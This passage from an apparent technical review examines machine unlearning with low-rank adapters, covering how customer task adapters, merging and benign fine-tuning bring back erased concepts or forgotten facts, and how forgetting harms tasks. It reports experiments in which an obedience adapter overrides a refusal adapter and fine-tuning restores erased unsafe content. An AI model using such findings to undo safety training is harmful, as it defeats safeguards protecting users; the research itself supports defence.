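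The interactions for ESD in parallel are 6 to 8 points, mostly because a rate can't fall below zero. With the Pokémon adapter, for example, adding the two separate effects gives a predicted rate of −5%. The actual rate was 2.5%, which is lower than with the ESD adapter alone.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues, on harmful content in general, avoids the floor because the erasure was weaker. A classifier judged 82.0% of the base model's images inappropriate, compared with 41.4% with the ESD adapter. Adding a style adapter in parallel gave 42.6% for Pokémon, 51.2% for Naruto and 52.3% for Danbooru. With style training but no erasure, the rates were 74.7%, 81.0% and 83.4%, so the interactions are 8.5, 10.8 and 9.5 points. The style adapters therefore undid about a quarter of the erasure. Sequential training undid more, with rates between 60% and 70%. They present parallel training as an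 effective way to prevent relearning, which fits their nudity results better than these.

Subtracting the sequentially trained Pokémon adapter from the original base made the model produce less nudity, even for prompts that asked for it. The adapter had apparently learned to reverse the erasing adapter's effect along with learning the cartoon style. It learned the reversal first, since nudity returned early in training and the style came later.

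The same thing happened with an adapter that learned a particular pair of sneakers from five photographs. On the original base model, with no erasing adapter running, the sneaker adapter produced harmful images 62% of the time when trained sequentially and 32% of the time when trained in parallel.

### A refusal adapter and an obedience adapter

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*. They trained the task adapter on 30 examples in which the assistant obeys every instruction, and the safety adapter on 10 to 30 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then joined the two adapters, weighting the safety adapter by λ and the task adapter by 1 − λ. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share with the worst rating.

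| Weight of the safety adapter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful answers (%) | 44.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 2.0 |

The safety adapter did little at low weights and then worked almost completely at 0.4. A provider therefore can't assume that an adapter running at 30% of its strength keeps 30% of its effect. Because the weights sum to one, the task adapter weakened as the safety adapter strengthened, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in harmfulness came from that. The harmfulness results also leave out the base model alone and the safety adapter alone, so readers can't calculate the interaction between the two adapters. At 0.4, the model tended to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

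An adapter that teaches total obedience is a harsh test of one that teaches refusal. The low-rank experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues is closer to normal customer use because its task adapters taught languages, code and mathematics. The safety vector restored only part of the lost safety in that experiment too.

### Four routes by which forgetting fails

A task adapter can cancel the suppression by writing back the signal that the forgetting adapter removed. In the earlier two-dimensional example, 0.3 of the signal returned this way. The sequentially trained style adapters seem to have done the same on a larger scale.

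The task adapter can also change activations in earlier layers so that the forgetting adapter misses some or all of what it should remove. Suppose the forgetting adapter removes the component along direction e₁, and the forgotten question normally reaches its layer as (1, 0). If the task adapter changes that input to (0.6, 0.8), the forgetting adapter removes the 0.6 and leaves the 0.8 along e₂. The answer returns if later layers can read the fact from the e₂ component.

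Changing activations alone can restore much of what a model has forgotten. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about invented authors, then trained the models to say they didn't know some of those facts. The unlearning left the early layers largely intact and acted mainly in the later ones. Adding a single fixed direction to the activations, without changing the weights, recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. But Xiang and colleagues calculated that direction from the change unlearning had caused, so an ordinary task adapter would have to produce it by chance. Their vector also counteracts the suppression instead of avoiding it, so it is only indirect evidence for this route.

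The task adapter may supply the facts itself, as with the fine-tuned adapters that *MAAT* edits.

The last route is dilution, where merging lowers the forgetting adapter's coefficient. Customers have a reason to lower it. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3%, and running all the updates at half strength restored it to 70.5%. A customer who chose the coefficient by task scores would pick the half-strength version and see no sign that it had also halved the forgetting. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) adds that merging tends to preserve what the merged models have in common and disturb what only one of them has learned, which usually includes suppression.

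The four-run comparison distinguishes some of these routes. The scores below are invented. To test for dilution, the runs use the reduced coefficients from the merge.

| Route (invented forget accuracy, %) | Base | Forgetting adapter | Task adapter | Both | Interaction | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 80 | 15 | 80 | 60 | +45 | The forgetting adapter's correction keeps its size |
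| Shifted activations | 80 | 15 | 80 | 60 | +45 | The correction shrinks |
| Supplied facts | 50 | 15 | 85 | 50 | 0 | The task adapter alone raises the score |
| Dilution | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 | The forgetting adapter works alone at full strength |

Cancellation and shifted activations give the same four scores, so to tell them apart the evaluator also has to measure the forgetting adapter's correction, s_F B_F A_F x, on forgotten questions with and without the task adapter. The evaluator can also raise s_F, which should overcome cancellation but will do little if shifted activations have made the correction very small. Neither test separates the two causes perfectly in a deep network, because cancelling a signal in one layer also changes the input to the next.

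Facts supplied by the task adapter are hard to detect when the base model already knew them well. It can't raise a score that is already near 100%, so its run looks normal. Searching the customer's training data for the forgotten facts is more reliable, if the customer allows it.

### Image models fine-tuned after forgetting

The broadest evidence on resurgence comes from models fine-tuned after the forgetting. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested seven erasing methods on Stable Diffusion in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024, revised September 2025). ESD, SDD and EraseDiff train the model to ignore a concept. SalUn and SHS find the weights most involved in the concept and train those. UCE calculates a change to the weights directly, and MACE combines a calculated change with low-rank training.

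The researchers erased 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), or unsafe content such as violence and hate. They then fine-tuned the model on images of the same general type that left out the erased concepts. For celebrities, they used about 250 generated pictures of other famous people. In most runs they trained a low-rank adapter for 1,000 steps, but in the UCE runs they updated all the weights. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

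| Method | Celebrities (%) | Iron Man (%) | Objects (%) | Unsafe content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
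| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

(SDD has no result for unsafe content because it left the model unable to produce any images.)

Some of the small changes are weak evidence that forgetting lasts, because the model had forgotten little before fine-tuning. With UCE, the rate of unsafe content barely changed, but it was already 65% before fine-tuning. The same is true of SalUn on objects. UCE's result on celebrities is much stronger, because it had erased almost all of them and they stayed erased. The pattern also held on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where the rate of generating celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% with ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE.

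A small amount of training can bring an erased concept back. After MACE erased ten celebrities, training for 1,000 steps on 50 images restored them in 16% of cases, and training for 20 steps on 250 images restored them in 12%. More images or more steps raised the rate. Erasing more concepts at once made the return clearly worse only for ESD.

UCE may be stable because it changes only the matrices that connect words in the prompt to the image. It redirects a celebrity's name to something general, such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the forgotten concept did not return when they fine-tuned a UCE model with a low-rank adapter, and returned only slightly when they trained all the weights. This kind of edit suits concepts that depend on a name, which may be why UCE did so badly on unsafe content. A provider could store the edit as a weight difference and add it like an adapter,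 but someone might get around it by describing a person without naming them.

After fine-tuning, erased concepts sometimes appeared unrequested. For example, a prompt for an airplane could produce one of the erased cars. This happened for less than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method. Deliberate attempts to recover a concept are far more successful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* that optimizing the starting noise reactivated concepts across eight erasing methods.

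### A linear model of resurgence

To explain why unrelated images restore a concept, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze a much simpler diffusion model. Its input is a mixture of a clean image x₀ and random noise ε,

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

and it predicts the noise as Wx_t. The erasure is perfect, so W outputs nothing in the forgotten subspace C. The gradients from fine-tuning span another subspace, S. Write γ for the smallest squared cosine between a direction in S and the subspace C. The part of the gradient that lies in C is then at least

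2√(1 − α_t) · √γ

and the resulting change to the weights in C is at least

√(1 − α_t) · √γ / (α_t λ + 1 − α_t)

where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images in any forgotten direction. (The paper's main result is twice this value, but its proof supports the one given here.)

The denominator reflects the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. If the fine-tuning images hardly vary in the forgotten directions, the curvature is low and a small gradient can move the weights far. With α_t = 0.9 and γ = 0.04, for example, the minimum change is 0.06 when λ is 1 and 0.58 when λ is 0.01.

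The paper concludes that any overlap between S and C makes some resurgence inevitable. The bound doesn't quite establish that, because γ is zero as soon as S contains one direction perpendicular to C. But working through a single forgotten direction shows why the concept returns. If w is the model's weight in that direction, the gradient is

2[w(α_t λ + 1 − α_t) − √(1 − α_t)]

Erasure has set w to 0, which leaves a gradient of −2√(1 − α_t), so training raises w whatever the new images show. The noise covers every direction, and a model that leaves one out makes worse predictions there, so training restores that direction.

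This conclusion is stronger than the paper's, but it applies to an even simpler case. Real erasing methods suppress a concept for certain prompts instead of deleting a direction for all inputs, so fine-tuning on other prompts may not expose the gap as clearly, and UCE's results suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

### Benign fine-tuning of language models

Forgotten text can return just as completely in language models. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, unlearning with NPO lowered a model's score for reproducing BBC news articles from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about what a word refers to, raised the score back to 57.3.

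The choice of task made little difference in the same paper's experiments on hazardous biology. After unlearning with RMU, average accuracy during fine-tuning was 58 or 59% for each of the six tasks, which ranged from mathematics to film reviews. If forgotten knowledge returned because the new data were about a similar subject, accuracy would probably have varied more between tasks.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. The researchers took a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that knew the invented authors in TOFU and made it forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it in one of two ways and tested whether it could give the ten authors' full names:

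- on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born;
- on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

Under all three unlearning methods, training on full-name questions about other authors brought back more of the names than training on questions about the authors whose names had been unlearned. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, the full-name questions restored the names within a few updates, while the questions about the unlearned authors restored none.

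The answers all used nearly the same sentence, and unlearning lowered the probability of that stock wording more than the probability of the names. Fine-tuning on the same wording therefore restored the names along with the sentence. The gradients of the same-form questions were also much better aligned with those of the forgotten questions.

In an earlier benchmark, training on texts closer in topic to the forgotten material restored more of it, but the larger sets of texts also got more training steps. When the researchers gave every set the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. For a model that had forgotten Harry Potter, even training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as training on descriptions of the characters.

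Sentence form may also have contributed to the results for celebrities. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts such as "A portrait of [name]" and used the same wording to test for the erased celebrities. A provider that screens customers' data only for forgotten names would miss the risk from similar sentence forms. A customer-service adapter trained on thousands of questions like "What is the address of [customer]?" could be more likely to bring back a forgotten address than an adapter trained on a biography of the person's sister.

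The provider can reduce the risk by varying the wording of the forget-set questions before unlearning. When the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase them, fine-tuning on full-name questions no longer restored the names after 50 unlearning steps. Rephrasing also preserved more of the information the model was meant to keep. For retained authors, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.10 to 0.41. The method takes little enough effort to try with any forgetting adapter.

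They also found that low-rank fine-tuning restored the names faster and more completely than training all the weights. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that how the model was made to forget also matters. In one comparison, low-rank fine-tuning on Pokémon images raised the share of unsafe images from 3.9% to 20.0% when the erasure was itself a low-rank adapter. When the erasure had changed all the weights, the share stayed at about 9%. Low-rank adapters may therefore be a poor way to make a model forget if customers will fine-tune it afterward.

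*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible theory. Training on a benign text also changes the probabilities of other texts, and it can raise the probability of answers that contain the forgotten knowledge more than that of the alternatives. This can happen because unlearning changes how often such answers appear without destroying the patterns behind them. The theory covers only knowledge that the model learned during fine-tuning, such as facts about TOFU's fictional authors, not facts from pretraining.

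Some forgetting survives later fine-tuning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) fine-tuned several unlearned models on unrelated data and then tested them on the forgotten facts. Accuracy was 3% with its own method, JensUn, after 400 unlearning steps, and 23% with RMU, the next best. Even a model retrained on 10 of 20 forgotten questions about one topic recovered at most one of the remaining answers. Resurgence therefore depends heavily on how the provider trained the forgetting, as the invariance penalty described earlier also suggests.

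### Training in sequence and adding in parallel

In all of these experiments, fine-tuning started from a model that had already forgotten, whereas a customer's existing task adapter was usually trained on the original base. There are good reasons to expect the customer's adapter to restore less, but no one has measured this for forgotten facts in a language model.

Unlearning makes a model worse at things that the new data may require. In the linear model it leaves a gap in the noise prediction, and in TOFU it suppresses ordinary phrases that other answers also use. A task adapter trained on top of the forgetting repairs this damage because the repair lowers the loss. The original base has no such damage. In the single-direction calculation, its weight is already √(1 − α_t)/(α_t λ + 1 − α_t) if the new images vary as much in that direction as the old ones did. The gradient is then zero, so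 the task adapter learns nothing in that direction.

Kim and colleagues' experiments fit this argument well, since they changed only whether the erasing adapter was attached during training. Averaged over the three styles, exposed body parts appeared in 17.1% of images with ESD and 29.1% with SDD after sequential training, compared with 6.1% and 1.8% after parallel training. Results from fine-tuning after forgetting therefore probably overestimate how much forgotten behavior returns with an adapter that a customer has already trained.

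The strongest evidence against the argument is the invariance paper's finding that NPO and ordinary fine-tuning change the original model's weights in opposite directions. The two updates had a cosine of −0.92, even though they were trained independently. If the fine-tuning update were half as large as the forgetting update, adding them would cancel 46% of the forgetting update along its own direction. Fine-tuning the model after unlearning gave a cosine of only −0.41, so on this measure, adding the updates in parallel looks worse than training in sequence.

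It is hard to know how much weight to give that figure, because it describes whole-model updates, and the separately trained low-rank adapters discussed earlier had cosines close to zero. A whole-model cosine can also be large because of changes unrelated to the forgotten content. Kim and colleagues measured behavior directly, which is stronger evidence, but only for images. Someone could settle the question for language models with a fairly small experiment, training a mathematics adapter once with a TOFU forgetting adapter attached and once without it.

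Parallel training doesn't prevent the other ways forgotten behavior can return. A task adapter trained on the original base can still contain the forgotten facts or shift the activations that the forgetting adapter takes as input, and merging can weaken the forgetting.

The difference also affects how a provider should have new customers' adapters trained. Merging the forgetting adapter into the base gives the provider the most control over the running model, but anyone who trains a new adapter on that merged base is training in sequence. A provider that trains adapters on its own servers can avoid this by detaching the forgetting adapter during training and reattaching it before the model goes into service. To avoid it, customers who train on their own machines would need the original weights, which still contain everything the provider wanted the model to forget.

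## When a forgetting adapter harms the task, and whether lowering its strength helps

A forgetting adapter can suppress everything it should and still weaken the skill that the customer's task adapter teaches. The provider's training protects against this only on the retain set, and only without the task adapter attached. For a retain-set activation x, the retain loss keeps the correction B_F A_F x small, or at least harmless to the answer, but it does not limit the correction for other inputs.

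A customer's input gives the base model an activation z, which may point in directions that no retain example used. The task adapter's changes in earlier layers then shift z by some amount δ, so the forgetting adapter's correction becomes

s_F B_F A_F z + s_F B_F A_F δ

A provider can find the harm from z by running the customer's questions on the base model with the forgetting adapter alone. The harm from δ appears only when both adapters run, and it can easily be larger. For example, suppose z has a cosine of 0.02 with the forgetting adapter's reading direction. If the task adapter shifts z by 20% of its length, in a direction whose cosine with that reading direction is 0.5, the response rises sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.12.

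This kind of shift is more likely when the task resembles the forgotten subject, as with the medical adapter and the virology deletion, because the two adapters probably use some of the same features.

### Harm near the forgotten subject

A linear correction can't change abruptly between neighboring inputs. For a forgotten activation x and a customer's activation z,

‖B_F A_F z‖ ≥ ‖B_F A_F x‖ − ‖B_F A_F‖ · ‖x − z‖

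where ‖B_F A_F‖ is the most that the adapter can stretch any input of length 1. If the correction to x has size 1, the adapter stretches nothing by more than 1, and x and z are 0.3 apart, then the correction to z is at least 0.7. To spare z completely, the adapter would have to stretch some inputs by a factor of more than 3, which could do more damage elsewhere.

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased the style Abstractionism from an image generator. The model was then less accurate on other styles whose text embeddings were more similar to that of Abstractionism, which they explain with a similar inequality.

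The most detailed measurements in language models come from *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025). They took 584 topics from a test of hazardous biology, found the Wikipedia articles closest to each one, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions at increasing distances from the forgotten material. All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most near the forgotten material. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while with TAR and GradDiff it stayed well below the original model's at every distance. The curves of average accuracy loss against distance were nearly identical on three other base models, so the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of base model.

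Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, showed little harm. A provider that reports only such a score therefore tells a medical customer very little. It could publish a distance curve with each forgetting adapter so that customers can see roughly where their own work falls on it.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterward. They first wrote questions around keywords from the forget set, such as asking how to mix ingredients for a recipe when the forgotten text describes mixing an explosive. The rate of incomplete or meaningless answers to these questions reached 75.2%. It reached 98.7% on a set of less closely related questions, but they had trained another model to search for failures and kept only the worst cases, so that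 figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests fail. The 75.2% is more informative, though for three of the four methods they had continued training until the model gave no harmful answers at all, which probably increased the damage.

Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning produced new failures elsewhere. A provider that adds one customer's task to its retain set may therefore harm another customer's task instead.

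It is also hard to predict from the facts being forgotten what other knowledge will be harmed. *PrivUn* (2026) found that forgetting some people's personal details also suppressed other people's, and that this spread through shared representations rather than explicit links such as social networks. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models handling images and text can also fail in ways that arise from combining the two.

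*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that included low-rank updates. The researchers fine-tuned the small language model Phi-1.5 on three novels, then subtracted an update trained only on the first Harry Potter book. The table shows the percentage drop in overlap between the model's text and each book. Similarity is the cosine between the outputs of models trained on the two books.

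| Book | Similarity to the forgotten book | Drop, all weights (%) | Drop, low-rank update (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book (forgotten) | – | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| Second Harry Potter book | 0.50 | 34.7 | 24.1 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.24 | 15.1 | 13.8 |

When the update changed all the weights, the model lost almost as much of the second book as of the first. The low-rank update preserved more of the second book, but the model lost about 14% even on Jane Austen. A forgetting adapter trained with a retain set should do better, since subtraction uses none. These measurements come from models without a task adapter, so they cover the harm from z but not the harm from δ.

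### Projecting the adapter away from retained activations

UUE, the full-matrix forgetting adapter of Wang and colleagues, limits harm by restricting which parts of a feed-forward layer's output it can read:

- It runs the retain set through the base model and collects the layer's outputs as the columns of a matrix H_R.
- It computes the eigenvectors of H_R H_Rᵀ, a set of perpendicular directions whose eigenvalues measure how heavily the retained outputs use them. It keeps only directions with an eigenvalue below a threshold γ and builds N, the projection onto them.
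- For each token in the forget set, it finds a small change to the output that makes the original answer more likely, and takes the exact opposite of the resulting vector as its target.
- It solves directly for an update E that moves the forgotten outputs toward their targets, subject to E = EN.

The projection guarantees that

‖E H_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖

At the standard setting of γ = 0.01, the total change to the retained outputs is at most a tenth of the update's size. The same projection also limits forgetting, because the adapter can't change outputs it is meant to forget if they have no component in the free directions.

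The choice of target can increase the harm to the task on inputs outside the retain set. In the two-dimensional layer from earlier, removing the forgotten signal took 0.6 from the task. Targeting the opposite of the signal instead of zero roughly doubles the update, so the task would lose about 1.2.

Wang and colleagues varied the method's settings while making Phi-1.5 forget 1% of the authors in TOFU. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the original answers.

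| Setting | Forgotten answers | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Standard (γ = 0.01, middle layers) | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| γ = 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Early layers | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Late layers | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The choice of layers mattered much more than the threshold. Changing an early layer did a lot of harm to the retained answers, possibly because the change passes through every later layer. Removing the projection also substantially lowered scores on retained material, without improving forgetting. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of Wikipedia passages in the retain set, retained performance held up at first and then declined. The forgetting score hardly moved, so a provider that tracks only forget accuracy won't notice that its retain set is too small.

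The method preserved less accuracy on tests close to the forgotten subject. On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.5% to 37.0%. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, where the evaluation focused on topics similar to biology and cybersecurity, from 60.8% to 48.7%. The experiments did not include a customer's task or a second adapter.

Adding the customer's inputs to H_R can reduce the harm to the task, but the two-dimensional layer shows that it can also prevent forgetting or harm the retained outputs. Suppose the retain set contains only the output e₂ = (0, 1). The direction e₁ is then free, and the adapter can remove the forgotten signal without affecting e₂. Adding the task input (0.6, 0.8) changes the eigenvalues to 1.8 and 0.2. With γ at 0.01, no direction is free and forgetting is impossible. With γ at 0.3, the adapter can read the direction (3, −1)/√10, and the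 update that cancels the forgotten signal changes the task output by 0.33 instead of 0.6. But it also changes the output for e₂, which was previously unchanged, by 0.33, spreading the harm much as in Ko and colleagues' experiment.

The projection treats a direction as free if the base model's retained outputs hardly use it, but a task adapter may put its new skill in that direction. The provider could collect H_R with the customer's adapter running, but would then have to fit a separate forgetting adapter to each descendant.

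### Choosing directions that separate the two sets

ReGLU, the method in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026), keeps the ordinary low-rank adapter and the usual forget and retain losses. It changes the adapter's starting values and adds a penalty on the directions the adapter writes to.

To choose the starting values, it compares how strongly forgotten and retained examples use each direction of a layer's output. With C_F and C_R for the average of hhᵀ over the outputs h of each set, it computes

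C = (1 − β)C_F − βC_R

and takes the r eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Q. The adapter starts with B = Q and A = QᵀW₀. Say that forgotten examples have an average squared size of 4 along one direction and retained examples have 6, while along another direction the figures are 2 and 0.5. With β at 0.1, the scores are 3.0 and 1.75, so a rank-1 adapter would take the direction that both sets use heavily. With β at 0.3, they are 1.0 and 1.25, and it takes the one that retained examples mostly leave alone. A β of 0.3 worked best of the five values that Xiao and colleagues tried.

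The penalty ‖BᵀP‖², where the columns of P are the main directions of the retained outputs, discourages the adapter from changing outputs along those directions. The adapter may still respond to a customer's input, but its correction should be in directions that retained answers don't depend on. The customer's answers may depend on them, however, and the penalty doesn't account for that.

Xiao and colleagues tested both parts on Zephyr-7B. The table shows average accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, which started at 54.6%. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The inverted hinge loss is a bounded alternative to gradient ascent.

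| Adapter | With GradDiff (%) | With inverted hinge loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| Chosen starting values only | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Penalty only | 40.4 | 45.0 |
| Both (ReGLU) | 35.1 | 41.4 |

Xiao and colleagues considered only versions of each model that kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score, then picked the one that forgot most. The table therefore shows how much more a provider can remove with ReGLU for the same general damage, but not how much damage ReGLU prevents at a given level of forgetting. They did not test a downstream task.

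On the same model, the low-rank version of UUE reached 34.5%, almost the same as ReGLU's 35.1%, but kept only 81% of its MMLU score. ReGLU looks better on these numbers, though the two groups may have used different MMLU questions.

The penalty made the adapter only slightly more perpendicular to the directions it was supposed to avoid. Xiao and colleagues measured this as 1 minus the average squared cosine between the columns of B and P, so a perfectly perpendicular adapter would score 1. On Llama-2-7B, ReGLU scored 0.87 with the penalty and 0.82 without it. Two random directions in a layer that wide would score above 0.999, so the adapter was still writing heavily into those it was supposed to avoid.

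A provider that uses ReGLU should also check how its software handles the adapter's starting values, which are not zero. If the software subtracts them from the base weights for training, as PiSSA does, the provider has to convert the adapter before adding it to the original base.

### The curve traced by the forgetting coefficient

Both methods need a new training run, but anyone who controls the scaling coefficients can turn the forgetting adapter down without one. One can measure the effect by keeping the task coefficient s_T at 1, raising s_F from 0, and recording forget accuracy and task accuracy at each step. The results form a curve from the customer's original model to one that forgets thoroughly but may do the task badly.

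The curve is easy to calculate for the two-dimensional layer with b = (0.5, 0). The table lists signals along e₁, and the model gives the forgotten answer when its signal exceeds 0.2.

| s_F | Forgotten signal, base | Forgotten signal, with task adapter | Task signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

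A provider that tuned the coefficient on the base model alone would choose 0.8, the lowest value that suppresses the answer there. With this task adapter also running, the answer comes back at 0.8 and even at 1.0. The provider needs 1.1, which leaves the customer with 40% of the original task signal. Lowering the coefficient would help the customer's task but bring the answer back.

Averaging the adapters doesn't give a point on this curve, because it halves s_T along with s_F and so weakens both.

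For small coefficients, the customer's loss grows roughly as

L(s_F) ≈ L(0) + g · s_F + ½ h · s_F²

where g is the slope of the loss in the direction of the forgetting update and h is its curvature. If the customer trained all the weights until the loss stopped falling, g is close to zero, and halving s_F removes about three quarters of the harm. A low-rank task adapter gives less assurance, because its training flattens the loss only in directions the adapter can reach. If g dominates, halving s_F removes only half of the harm.

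Forgetting changes more abruptly with adapter strength. Lee and colleagues moved an image generator in small steps from its original weights to its unlearned ones, which amounts to raising s_F from 0 to 1. For many concepts, the pictures looked unchanged over a wide range of s_F, then the concept suddenly vanished and a classifier's accuracy dropped from near 100% to 0. The threshold differed between concepts. The refusal adapter described earlier also took effect abruptly as its weight rose.

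If forgetting in language models works like this too, modest reductions are worth trying. If the threshold is 0.7, a coefficient of 0.75 keeps all of the forgetting and, when curvature dominates, removes about 44% of the harm, but at 0.65 the forgetting is gone. An adapter that covers many facts can go only as low as the highest of their thresholds, so a single fact with a high threshold may keep the coefficient up for all the others.

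Researchers commonly hold general performance at 95% and accept whatever forgetting results, as Xiao and colleagues did. A provider with a legal duty to delete must instead set the amount of forgetting it needs, measured with the customer's adapter running, and then use the lowest coefficient that achieves it. Higher coefficients can do considerable harm to the task, as the CIFAR-100 results at two strengths showed.

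### When no coefficient works

Li and colleagues worked out when a suitable coefficient λ exists. Their combined model adds one update, trained for a task to keep, at full strength, and λ times another update, trained for a task to forget. A negative λ therefore subtracts the second update. Whether a suitable λ exists depends on α, the cosine between the patterns that decide the correct label in each task.

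The proof covers a transformer with one attention layer and one head, which is much simpler than a real model. It assumes that tasks have two possible labels and that each input token carries the pattern that decides the label, carries the opposite pattern, or is irrelevant. The theorems don't specify the constants in the conditions on λ. The results also hold for suitable low-rank approximations of the updates.

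- If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0), zero or any negative λ removes the second task. The error on the kept task can grow in proportion to the size of λ, so λ must not be too large.
- If they are contradictory (α < 0), λ must be negative, and its size can go up to a constant divided by α².
- If they are aligned (α > 0), the proof offers only values of λ between zero and a small positive constant, and only when α is well below 1. Subtraction is not on the list.

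The medical adapter and the virology deletion are the aligned case. Training on the customer's task teaches the model part of what the provider wants removed, so subtracting that part also removes the customer's skill.

Li and colleagues also tested this on an image model that had to tell odd digits from even ones, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. They colored the digits red or green so that the color rules of two tasks were unrelated, the same or opposite. For each pair of tasks, they tried values of λ from −1 to 2 and chose the one with the largest gap between the two accuracies.

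| Relation between the tasks | Best λ | Kept task (%) | Forgotten task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

With aligned tasks, subtracting nothing worked best, so the model kept almost all of its ability on the task it was meant to forget. With contradictory tasks, accuracy on that task was lowest, at 5.0%. The model still held the information, though, because reversing its answers to the two-way questions would make 95% of them correct.

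In the theory, a task counts as forgotten when λ is zero because the starting model never knew either task. A real base model usually knows what the provider wants to delete, so leaving out the second update would not remove that knowledge. The warning about aligned tasks doesn't depend on this assumption, and the Harry Potter results are consistent with it. For a task this close to the deleted material, no adapter strength will work well, so the provider has to change the adapter or run it only on some inputs.

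### Trimming entries and agreeing on signs

Another way to reduce harm is to remove the parts of a forgetting update that contribute little to forgetting. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) train a model on the same forget set 10 to 30 times with different training settings. They keep only the entries that have the same sign in every run, because entries whose sign changes with the settings are thought to have little to do with the forgotten material. They then average the remaining entries and subtract the result. TIES, introduced earlier, averages all the entries that agree with the winning sign, even if some runs disagree. If three runs give 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 for one weight, TIES uses 0.35 and NegMerge uses 0.

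They tested this on CLIP by making it forget each of eight image datasets in turn and checking for damage on ImageNet, a large general collection. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest of three models.

| Update subtracted | Forgotten datasets (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 63.3 |
| Best single run | 23.6 | 60.6 |
| Plain average of runs | 22.5 | 60.6 |
| TIES | 26.2 | 61.1 |
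| NegMerge | 20.8 | 60.4 |

The gain over a plain average is under two points, and TIES produced less forgetting than the best single run. Kim and colleagues found stronger evidence that unanimity isolates the right weights in a separate test, where they added the updates for a dataset of cars instead of subtracting them. The best single run and NegMerge both raised accuracy on cars to about 87%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.7% to 52.7% with the single run and only to 61.7% with NegMerge.

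A provider should apply the rule only to repeated trainings of its own forgetting adapter, because it has the same drawback as TIES when applied between a forgetting adapter and a task adapter. NegMerge also zeroes individual entries, so its output can no longer be written as the low-rank product BA. It changed 5 to 10% of CLIP's weights. The same share of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would be 0.8 to 1.7 million numbers, 6 to 13 times as many as a rank-16 adapter holds for that matrix.

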